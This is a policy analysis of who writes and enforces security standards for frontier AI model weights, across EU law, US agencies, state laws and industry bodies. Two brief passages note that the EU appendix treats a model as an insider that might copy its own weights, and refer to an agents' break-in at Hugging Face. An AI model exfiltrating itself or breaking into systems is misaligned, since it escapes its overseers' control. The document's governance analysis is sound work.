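A signatory starts by writing down a "security goal", which names the attackers its safeguards should stop, including malicious insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. An earlier draft set a minimum of RAND's level 3 or an equivalent, but the final text drops the number. The signatory then adopts the safeguards in an appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives. Among other things, it must keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, restrict and log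 access, and have outside testers check its defences.

These safeguards are closer to a frontier overlay than anything ISO or ETSI has published. They apply throughout the model's life, including before release, and end when the developer publishes the weights. The appendix also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights. It mentions limiting the rate of output from systems that can access the weights but gives no figure, so a developer could comply with a cap high enough for a full copy to be extracted in a weekend.

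### What a harmonised standard would change

A signatory can use the Code of Practice to show that it meets Article 55, but the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still decide that the signatory's safeguards are inadequate. If the Commission cited a harmonised standard for Article 55, any developer that followed it would have that presumption, whether or not it had signed the Code. This might suit Meta, which hasn't signed.

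A harmonised standard would also change who decides the text. The Commission's AI Office chose the Code's drafters, but national delegations would approve the standard, and few of their countries have a frontier developer. The standard would have to be more exact than the Code to justify the effort of writing it. But once the Commission had cited it, complying with it would protect developers from enforcement equally well whether its limits were loose or strict.

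ETSI says EN 304 223 is positioned to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems, which include those used to screen job applicants. But ETSI adopted the standard through the route for its members' own proposals, not the one for European Commission requests. So conforming to it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity with the Act, though it may help persuade a regulator.

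The standards that the Commission did request are late. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, including their cybersecurity, by April 2025. A complainant to the European Ombudsman has questioned the openness and mix of experts of the committee responsible, Joint Technical Committee 21. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, giving the missing standards as one of its main reasons. The EU has since postponed those duties.

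The 2023 request did not cover Article 55. If the Commission began preparing a request for frontier-model standards in January 2027 and the process took as long as the 2024 average, the citation would come in early 2033. CEN and CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes shorter votes from late 2026 and, from early 2027, publication straight after a successful enquiry unless the committee makes technical changes. These changes should save months, but drafting would still take years. The Commission could also write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate, and these carry the same presumption.

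### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the article applied have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now require a developer to hand over documents and information. On security, it could usefully ask for the written security goal, the register of places that hold the weights, the results of outside tests and the list of people who can approve an export. It has to state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer. The Commission can therefore get information about the training cluster that CAISI's voluntary agreements apparently don't provide.

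If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and ultimately restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

These powers make the lack of a standard matter more. A developer that receives a request knows what the Commission can do to it, but not what level of protection would count as adequate. The Commission also needs a standard, because a company it fined would ask a court why 180 days to copy the weights was too short.

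### Standards in American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and how it secures unreleased weights. The statute doesn't name a standard or set a minimum, so a company could truthfully say that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 and little else. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a company breaking its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

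SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would let private organisations write the standards they use to check AI developers, subject to state approval. An organisation would apply to the state with a plan for verifying that developers have reduced certain risks. If the state approved the plan, developers could volunteer for verification. An early version of the bill offered participating developers some protection in lawsuits.

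That arrangement could bring several workable methods into use quickly. It could also let developers choose the most lenient verifier, since verifiers would compete for developers' fees. The state would have to compare plans from organisations that understood the technology better than its officials did, which would be much easier with a common standard.

Illinois requires safety audits under SB 315. When an audit checks a developer against its own published framework, the developer has written most of the criteria. An auditor could catch a company that used one approval for an export after promising two, but could not fault it for breaking the framework if the framework didn't cover exports.

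| Instrument | Who writes the yardstick | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Experts chosen by the AI Office; the developer sets its security goal | The Commission |
| EU harmonised standard, if one existed | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | The developer, with reference to outside standards | The state's attorney general |
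| California SB 813, as designed | The verification organisation, with state approval | The same organisation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly the developer, if the audit tests its own framework | An outside auditor |

An American legislature could close much of the gap with one sentence requiring frameworks to meet a named standard, though the law's effect would then depend on that standard's quality. Citing EN 304 223 would give auditors an inventory and a set of incident plans to check, but they would again have only the word "proportionate" to judge the security of model weights by.

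### Whether formal bodies are too slow

ISO/IEC 27090 is good evidence for the complaint. Work on it began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* uses the project as an example of the tedium and risks of ISO's process. The final draft dates from June 2026, one month before the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and a committee can do little more than correct errors in a final draft. The standard published in October could therefore hardly have drawn on the break-in, the most important incident of the summer. Two days after the standard came out, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices based on such incidents.

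The European Commission also considers the process "much too slow".

EN 304 223 is the best evidence against the complaint that formal standards bodies are too slow. It went from British code to European Standard in a little over ten months, or nearly 19 months counting from the government's first call for views. Agreeing on a text usually takes the longest, and the British government brought one it had already consulted on. ETSI then had to check it, adapt it and put it to a vote. Another government, NIST or a developers' forum could bring a text to ETSI in the same way.

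The British text was also easy to agree on because it was so general. Delegations that accept "proportionate protections" in a few months might argue for years over a traffic limit. The ten months therefore show that a formal body can agree quickly on basic requirements, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a demanding control for a handful of companies.

Slow updates to a standard do less harm when its controls stay useful for years. An inventory of assets, least privilege, separate environments and a tested incident plan were sensible ten years ago and probably will be in ten years' time, so a developer loses little if the document requiring them is four years old. The developer also benefits because customers in more than 30 countries recognise the document, and neither NIST nor a rival can change it overnight.

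A numerical limit goes out of date faster. Suppose a harmonised standard required that copying the weights take at least 180 days, and fourfold compression then cut the actual time to 45 days. A developer that still met the written limit would keep its presumption of conformity until the standards body revised the text or the Commission withdrew the citation. In that case, a standard that is slow to change would be worse than none, because it would protect the developer from a regulator who had noticed the problem.

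The drafters could avoid this by separating the lasting requirement from the number, much as SP 800-53 separates its controls from their parameters. The formal standard would require developers to limit how fast weights can leave, measure the limit after compression and keep evidence for an assessor. A faster body would set the number of days in a shorter document and update it when compression improved. European law makes this second document awkward, because the Commission checks the exact text it cites and would be reluctant to give legal effect to text another organisation writes later. An American statute or purchasing rule could name both documents and require an agency to approve each new number.

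## Whether each body has the capacity

A body can have the authority to write a security standard but lack the capacity to write a good one. Capacity here means money, technical staff, access to unreleased models, the ability to handle secrets, and speed. A body can have some of these without the others. For example, the NSA protects secrets better than any other candidate, but under Executive Order 14409 it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer submits it.

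*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It lists leadership and institutional capacity as one of four foundations of a successful regime, along with clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Where any of the four was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

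| Body | Money | Technical staff | Access to unreleased models | Handling secrets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | About $10 million a year for CAISSI, plus a loan | CAISSI has less than a third as many staff as the UK institute | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | Trade secrets by agreement; classified tests with other agencies | 17 to 28 months for the overlays, on current plans |
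| SISC | Not public | Not public | Only if a developer submits a model | Foreign intelligence and other classified material | At most 30 days for a review under the order |
| CISA | $495 million cut proposed for fiscal year 2026 | About 3,200 before the cuts, about 2,200 by June 2025 | Supporting role | Incident and vulnerability reports | October practices, with NIST and the NSA, in about three months |
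| MITRE | Depends heavily on government contracts | Own staff run ATLAS; 16 organisations helped with its recent expansion | ATLAS doesn't need it | Runs research centres for the federal government | Updates ATLAS monthly |
| FMF | More than $10 million for research and evaluations in nearly three years | Relies on its members' engineers | Its members build the models | Members' secrets, under a contract | 20 months from founding to an information-sharing agreement |
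| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | More than three times CAISSI's | By agreement with developers | Works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Findings ready for the release documents of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable |

No body is strong in every column. The UK institute comes closest, but it works for another government and most leading developers are American.

### CAISSI's money and leadership

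CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a $10 million loan that the centre receives over two years from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

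Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. It therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on higher salaries or more computing power.

The centre's funding has not kept up with its work. It received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over roughly the same period, the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to five.

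NIST as a whole can spend more on AI than CAISI's budget suggests. The 2026 funding deal provided $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which CAISI could receive up to $10 million, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. The rest presumably supports work elsewhere in NIST, including the laboratory that produces much of its cybersecurity guidance.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. According to SecureWorld, he had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

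The lack of a permanent director probably harms standards work more than testing. Testing can continue without one, particularly since the technical staff have a strong reputation in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI. For standards, someone has to commit staff to a document for several years and defend it when a developer objects, and an acting director who also runs NIST has little time for either.

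### What CAISSI stopped publishing

In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of particular models, according to Transformer. Two sources familiar with the centre's role told the publication that the centre was continuing its testing and research. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, and it did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

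The centre was still testing models in July and writing general guidance in the autumn, but it had stopped publishing its model assessments. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it said on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Three weeks earlier, the centre had issued the practices on agent incidents with the NSA and CISA. Sixteen days after the article, NIST released CAISSI's draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do.

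The centre seems to work fairly fast for its size. If all of its 40 or more completed evaluations came after the first testing agreements in August 2024, it completed about two a month. But an evaluation can be anything from a quick check to weeks of work, so the count is weak evidence of quality.

Transformer points out that OpenAI's release document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British testers might be better, or the American centre may have reported faults privately, as it did in its earlier work with Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which, because the assessments are unpublished.

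The halt also affects whoever writes the security standards. When a published assessment shows that attackers got past a particular safeguard, NIST can require a stronger one and auditors know what to try. Developers still learn about faults in their own models, but no longer learn from the centre's reports on other companies' models. The centre could restore much of that benefit by publishing only the type of weakness and the defence against it, much as ATLAS does.

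### Budgets and staff at NIST and CISA

Fiscal year 2027 began in October without a full-year budget. A temporary measure funds the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such measures usually hold agencies to the previous year's funding level and prevent them from starting new programmes.

The amounts under discussion for 2027 are much larger for CAISSI but smaller for NIST's laboratories:

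| Source | CAISSI | NIST laboratory programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | $10 million, or $11 million in NIST's slides | $843.9 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | $729.2 million |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | Up to $15 million | $725.4 million |
| H.R. 9363, a separate House bill | $20 million a year | Not covered |

Both 2027 plans would cut laboratory funding by about 14%, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which is also the source for the figures on the administration's request. NIST said it would protect AI and cybersecurity within the smaller total, so the people who write its security guidance might escape the cuts. But NIST has promised to finish its overlays in 2027 only if it has the resources, and a smaller laboratory budget would make that less likely.

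The House Appropriations Committee (2026) attached new duties to its funding. CAISSI's $15 million would have to cover a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. NIST would also have 180 days to produce both guidance on open-source models and a voluntary framework for securing AI systems, with topics including supply chains, access controls and continuous monitoring. Some of the extra $5 million would therefore pay for these duties. A framework written in six months would probably resemble the October practices more than a catalogue of exact controls.

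The Senate has made less progress. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISSI. The bill text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), is dated 12 November and carries a notice that it was still a draft for the committee's own use. H.R. 9363 would also give the centre a permanent legal basis, but it would only authorise the $20 million, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

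CISA is much larger than CAISI, but TechTarget's *News brief* reported that about 1,000 of CISA's 3,200 employees had left by June 2025 through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs. The team of advisers who help organisations around the country use federal resources had shrunk from 164 to about 97. CISA's executive director maintained that the agency could still do its job.

The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting a further $495 million from CISA. It would have cut the budget of the National Risk Management Center, the part of CISA responsible for the National Critical Functions, by 73%. That centre would be the obvious place for the review of vulnerable functions that Ee and colleagues wanted. These figures are from mid-2025 and the cut was a proposal, so they don't show how large CISA is today. The agency has since helped write the October practices and the November alert, which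 suggests that it can still produce guidance, but helping thousands of hospitals and water companies follow that guidance takes far more people.

### How fast models change and how slowly standards do

NIST's overlay project will take about 17 months from the August 2025 concept paper if NIST finishes in January 2027, and about 28 months if it finishes in December 2027. The delays so far make January unrealistic.

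Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index of models' capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading model typically held first place on that index for roughly seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 17 times during a 28-month project. The true number could be lower, since a few models may have led for much longer, but the market would still be very different by the time NIST finished the overlays.

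Delay does the most damage to rules written for particular models. A rule might require an isolated network for any model that scores above 60% on a named hacking test. If NIST took two years to agree on the rule, nearly every new model might pass 60% by then, and the rule would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. A rule that named specific models would be even less useful, because thieves would have moved on to newer ones.

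By contrast, a rule that two people must approve any export of weights works the same way for each new model. A developer's security needs also change less often than the seven-week figure suggests. The lead may pass to a competitor or to a model that is only slightly better, and neither change makes an existing access control less useful.

The numbers in a durable control, such as how often someone reviews the traffic logs, would still need separate updates. CAISI's tests would be good evidence of when to update them, which is another reason to resume publishing the general findings.

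Guidance on how to test models also goes out of date more slowly than a list of which models are dangerous. Developers could apply the method in CAISI's November draft to later models. The draft's comment period alone lasts 90 days, nearly twice as long as the typical leader stayed in first place. That delay is acceptable for a method but would be hard to justify for a decision about one model.

### Borrowed staff and outside help

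Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI needed resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Experts who can test frontier models earn much more in industry, so government may find it easier to attract them for two years than for a career. They would also bring recent knowledge of how developers work.

The centre would then depend on people who may soon want a job at the companies they are testing. It could bar them from working on their former employer's models, but with only five companies under agreement, that would exclude each researcher from a large part of the work. A two-year tour would also end before a 28-month overlay project did. And researchers who saw what happened to Burns may hesitate to give up equity for a government job. Staff on loan from the NSA or the Energy Department's laboratories would have fewer commercial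 conflicts, but their agencies might recall them in a crisis, when CAISI needed them most.

A federally funded research centre offers more continuity because a private organisation runs it for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. The centre can usually pay more than the civil service. It also accepts limits on competing with ordinary companies, which makes it easier for them to share secrets with it. NIST already sponsors such a centre for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs, so NIST could use it to add engineers to the overlay project without setting up a new body.

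But such a centre depends on its sponsor's contract, and that dependence nearly interrupted the CVE list in 2025. NIST would also come to depend on the contractor. If MITRE's engineers were the only people who understood why an overlay set a particular limit, NIST would struggle to correct a mistake or hire anyone else to revise the document.

If paid outside assessors did the inspections, developers would bear most of the cost. Mitch and colleagues set out options in which third-party assessors check companies that want to sell to the federal government or earn an industry certificate. Their strictest option, in which the government enforces standards meant to stop hostile states, includes inspections and penetration tests by the government itself. That division seems sensible, because a private firm can check whether a developer keeps its access logs but would find it hard to judge defences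 against a foreign intelligence service whose methods are classified.

An assessor depends on its client for fees and access. The Associated Press notes that the leading developers promote independent evaluation firms but can limit what the firms see and can stop using them. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill that Transformer describes, would make frontier companies use licensed auditors and put the centre in charge of licensing. A company could then replace an auditor it disliked only with another licensed one, though it could still ignore the auditor's recommendations. Developers could also pay into a common fund, with CAISSI choosing the auditors and paying them from it, so that an auditor's next contract would depend less on a favourable report.

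### More money for permanent staff

More funding for the centre has unusually wide support. Kratsios told the same hearing that the centre would benefit from it, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to provide it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop.

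If each expert cost $400,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. The administration's request of $28 million would pay for 70, and $100 million for 250. CAISI couldn't hire 250 experts quickly, so a jump to $100 million would probably go largely to contractors. A steadier increase would let it build up staff who could supervise the contractors.

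Any increase would leave the centre dependent on yearly decisions by Congress and the administration, either of which could punish it for an unwelcome finding. One alternative is for Congress to charge frontier developers a fee for testing. The Patent and Trademark Office, which is also part of the Commerce Department, would receive about $5.2 billion in user fees under the House committee's 2027 bill. Congress would have to set the amount of the testing fee in law, because a centre that negotiated its income with five companies would be about as dependent on them as their own industry forum is.

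Any extra money should go first to permanent technical staff at CAISI and to the NIST team writing the overlays. Borrowed engineers leave, and permanent staff are needed to supervise contractors and notice when a paid assessor has approved a bad system. Increasing funding from $10 million to $28 million would not match the British institute's budget, but on the costs assumed above it could pay for 30 more experts and leave $6 million a year for computing and outside work.

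## What makes a standard-setter legitimate

A body with money and excellent engineers may still have no right to expect others to follow its standards. In a 2006 article on international institutions, the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane distinguished two senses of legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the sociological sense if people accept its right to set rules, and in the normative sense if they have good reason to accept it.

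Acceptance matters because voluntary standards have no effect until companies adopt them. Mitch and colleagues concluded that security regimes seem more legitimate, and probably get better compliance, when they are open and involve the companies they affect. But companies can accept a regime for other reasons. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, Graham Brookie wrote in June that Executive Order 14409 had the necessary support from both parties and industry. By August, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suspected that developers were going along because resisting would leave them worse off. If she is right, their cooperation is evidence of the government's bargaining power but not much evidence that its process deserves support.

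### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on the participation of the governed and legitimacy based on good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the quality of the procedure that connects participation to results. She thought good results could partly make up for weak participation, but a careful procedure couldn't make up for a bad rule. She also thought a corrupt or secretive procedure would cast doubt even on a good rule.

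Organizations that write security standards for frontier AI can't yet base much of their legitimacy on results. Thefts by intelligence services are rare and may go unnoticed, so it could take years to learn whether a control worked. Until then, outsiders have to judge a standard-setter mainly by who took part and how it made decisions.

Participation in standard-setting matters even when all the participants are engineers. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of international product and accounting standards, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that technical standards create winners and losers. Companies did better when they heard about proposals early and had an effective national organisation to represent them.

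### Tests from American policy and trade law

In Circular A-119, OMB (2016), the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. To count as a voluntary consensus standards body, an organisation needs a process with five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on equal terms and see how the process works.
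- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: participants get notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to each other's objections and a fair way to resolve them.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: there is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

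The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, has historically required balance by limiting each interest category to one-third of the group that decides on a safety-related standard (ANSI, 2021). Under that limit, frontier developers could hold at most four seats on a committee of 12.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for international standards in 2000. Three have no real counterpart among the five attributes: standards should meet actual needs (effectiveness and relevance), they should not duplicate or conflict with each other (coherence), and poorer countries should get help taking part (the development dimension).

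| Ground | Question | Circular A-119 | WTO principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Can affected people take part, and does one interest dominate? | Openness, balance | Openness, development dimension |
| Procedure | Can they see drafts, get answers to objections and appeal? | Due process, appeals, consensus | Transparency, impartiality and consensus |
| Results | Does the standard reduce the risk at a tolerable cost? | Separate factors, such as the protection it provides and whether small companies can comply | Effectiveness and relevance, coherence |

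Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, interprets the WTO decision to mean that the process behind a standard makes it international, whatever the body that wrote it is called. ASTM competes with ISO and benefits from this interpretation. But if the interpretation is right, an American forum could write an international standard for frontier AI if it let other countries take part properly.

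The WTO principles are more useful here as criteria for legitimacy than as law. The agreement they interpret covers trade in goods and, as OMB notes, excludes services and government procurement. Most customers use frontier models as a service.

Failing these tests doesn't make a document unlawful either. Agencies can write their own standards when no suitable one exists, which is roughly the case for frontier model weights. Anyone can comment on NIST's guidance, but NIST makes the final decision and doesn't need consensus. Its legitimacy rests partly on being a public agency with a mandate from Congress, which can question its leaders and change its instructions.

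### The secret threshold for covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a part in designing a classified cyber benchmark and has its director determine which models count as covered. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo of 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that the same agency sets the standard and applies it, and that outside experts can't catch mistakes. A mistake would either delay a harmless model's release for no benefit or let a dangerous model out without safeguards. Liu adds that developers have less reason to volunteer when they can't see the test or check that it treats their competitors equally.

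Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. A centre would run a model against the benchmark in an isolated environment and report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short or gave an unclear result on each standard. The NSA's director would make the final decision, much as federal officials decide whether to approve a cloud service after an outside assessor has tested it. Liu estimates that the testing would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations. The low figure is three times CAISI's annual budget.

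These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors one of the four that Liu suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The assessors would also take the benchmark as given, so they might notice a scoring error but wouldn't be asked whether the threshold was right. Still, a director who overruled them would leave a written record of the disagreement that an inspector general or a congressional committee with clearance could read.

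Developers might well accept outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that such assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, although they can't replace a company's internal safety work.

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing a cyber benchmark would show adversaries which attack methods worry American officials most and give foreign developers a target to train towards. I think these are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should be classified.

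They are weaker reasons for hiding everything else. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have published thresholds for decades, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants officials to say publicly which kinds of capability trigger a review and what standard of evidence they apply.

De Mooy's analogy is imperfect, because a company knows the key length of its own product but may not know what its model can do until someone tests it. Developers can count the computing power used in training, but she treats it only as a first screen, since further training that uses little computing power can add capabilities. A public rule could instead require review of, for example, any model that can break into a typical company network without human help. An adversary would learn almost nothing from that rule, and a small developer could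 tell roughly whether its model would need review.

Giving developers a right of appeal would require even less disclosure. De Mooy wants officials to explain each decision to the developer in writing, with narrow redactions, and to let the developer appeal to a different authority. The developer already has the model, so most of the explanation would be about its own product. She also wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to restrict it. That would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would be risky if the testers were late and no suitable power existed.

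The choice of "trusted partners", who get covered models early, needs the least secrecy. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that NIST publish criteria after taking comments, at an estimated one-time cost of $2.5 million. A partner would have to perform a critical-infrastructure function that the model would help with, have enough security to protect its access, and log its use. The public benefit would also have to match the partner's commercial advantage. An existing business relationship with the developer wouldn't be enough to qualify.

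Liu gives a precedent for choosing members without criteria. When CISA set up its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021, it drew the first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies, and its own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. A small water company has the same reason to ask about covered models, and the answer would be of little use to an attacker. Publishing the partners' names would be riskier, because thieves would then know whom else to target.

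Some civil-society critics object to the whole arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares it with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish criteria, take comments or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is fair for the procedure but less fair for the tests themselves because, unlike publishing a drug trial, publishing these tests could teach people how to cause the harm being tested for.

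The NSA wants to test more models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Foreign governments may be even warier of an agency that spies abroad.

### CAISSI's reported line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders may never learn much more, because both officials spoke anonymously and informal arrangements leave little paperwork.

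Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also use a finding against a company they dislike, which is a plausible worry after the White House forced out a director over his ties to Anthropic. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

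Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about money is fairly weak, because Congress decides the budget and the administration had already requested an increase before the arrangement became public. Prominence is more valuable to a small centre without a permanent director. A call from the White House could persuade another agency to lend it experts, or persuade the NSA to consider its views on the threshold. But informal backing can end when the official who offered it leaves.

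Elected leaders and their staff can reasonably ask CAISI to test for biological risks before cyber risks, because that is a choice about public priorities. They shouldn't decide whether a particular model passed. With an informal line, outsiders can't tell which of these they are doing.

Publishing results would make interference much easier to detect. The Associated Press says the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. A carmaker that suspects a decision was political can check that data. Developers and safety groups can't check CAISI's assessments of particular models this way, because it stopped publishing them in June. Interference with its guidance is easier to detect, since it releases drafts for comment and readers can compare them with the final text.

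Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute, worries that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if developers are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire their own evaluators. The White House could answer Koepke by publishing what CAISSI's role is and whom it reports to. Delegates on an international committee would also want to know whether a proposal from CAISSI reflected its engineers' judgement or the president's trade policy.

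### Rules written only by the companies they bind

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone wrote the rules of their planned Standards Authority, frontier developers would hold every vote. Under ANSI's traditional limit for a safety standard, they could hold at most a third. The independent board majority that Demis Hassabis proposed would be much better than full developer control, provided the board decided the text and didn't just approve a draft by a committee of members.

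A lack of balance can also have legal consequences. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit by NSS Labs, which tested security products, against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose principal members included Symantec, a maker of such products. The organisation asked the court to dismiss part of the case under a law that shields standards bodies from the strictest antitrust rule. The Justice Department intervened in June 2019, arguing that the law defines such bodies by the same five attributes as the circular, and that whether this one qualified was a question of fact. A frontier forum that wrote tests for its competitors' models could face the same argument.

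An industry group can write some standards without outsiders. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* accepts that consortium standards may suit some needs but recommends standards made under the WTO principles where broad interests are at stake. Developers could reasonably agree among themselves on a file format for exchanging attack reports. But they should involve outsiders in writing a rule on protecting model weights, because a thief could use a stolen model against people who have never dealt with the developer.

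Companies may also take rules more seriously if they helped write them. Mitch and colleagues think an industry-led certification scheme could give companies a sense of ownership and so lead them to adhere to it more meaningfully, although they expect its requirements to be more lenient. That is a good reason to include developers, but developers would probably feel some ownership even with only a third of the votes.

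Smaller developers and public-interest groups need more than an invitation to take part in writing standards. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and ways of working keep them out. If a committee takes one person two days a week, it uses 8% of a five-person non-profit's working time and almost none of Google's. Paying for delegates' time would help these groups more than offering them a free place on the committee.

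Foreign companies harmed by a private standard have few remedies. Mavroidis and Wolfe (2017) argue in *Private Standards and the WTO* that, without central enforcement, the best the WTO can do for them is require standard-setters to be transparent. A Canadian or French developer might then read a harmful draft in time to object, but it would still have no vote.

### Whether expertise can replace representation

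Developers could reply that security is a technical subject and that adding more interests to the committee would only produce worse rules. They could point out that passengers don't vote on how thick an aircraft's wing should be. Some premises of this argument are stronger than others.

Many of the questions a security standard must answer are technical. An engineer can measure how long a copy of the weights would take to leave through a bandwidth-capped link, and a representative of an affected group, such as patients, would add nothing to the measurement. Circular A-119 similarly lets agencies ordinarily give less scrutiny to primarily empirical standards for measurement or testing than to less objective ones. But if the copy would take 180 days to leave, the measurement doesn't settle whether that is long enough.

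It also assumes that the people writing the standard have the relevant expertise. Developers know their own networks best, but the NSA knows more about foreign intelligence services, and a hospital knows more about what happens when its systems fail. The Frontier Model Forum itself says in its 2025 report that outside assessors bring specialised expertise and fresh perspectives. So this assumption favours a committee with several kinds of expert over one made up only of developers.

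A further premise is that experts will say what they know even when it costs their employer money. I expect most engineers would answer a direct question honestly, but the employer chooses which engineer to send, and a committee of competitors may never ask about a control that none of them wants to pay for. Including independent experts reduces this problem, though they may hope to work for a developer later.

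The argument's last and weakest premise is that the people left out have nothing to add and no reasonable objection. Suppose a standard requires developers to record everything that employees with access to the weights do on their computers, and to vet staff with relatives abroad. A security expert can say how much this would reduce the risk from insiders, but the employees can explain what it would do to their privacy and careers, and might suggest a less intrusive way to get the same protection.

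Wider representation slows drafting, and the best-organised group isn't always the one with most at stake. A few independent experts and an open comment period are probably enough for a narrow question such as how to encrypt a checkpoint. The case for wider representation gets stronger the more a rule deals with who should bear a safeguard's costs and the remaining risk, rather than how the safeguard works.

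### Technical controls and the level of acceptable risk

A body can legitimately write technical controls without being entitled to decide how much risk society accepts. American policy already separates the two jobs. Circular A-119 encourages agencies to use voluntary consensus standards for matters such as test methods and sampling, but it does not limit their authority to determine acceptable risk and set the level of protection. That authority comes from statutes passed by elected legislators.

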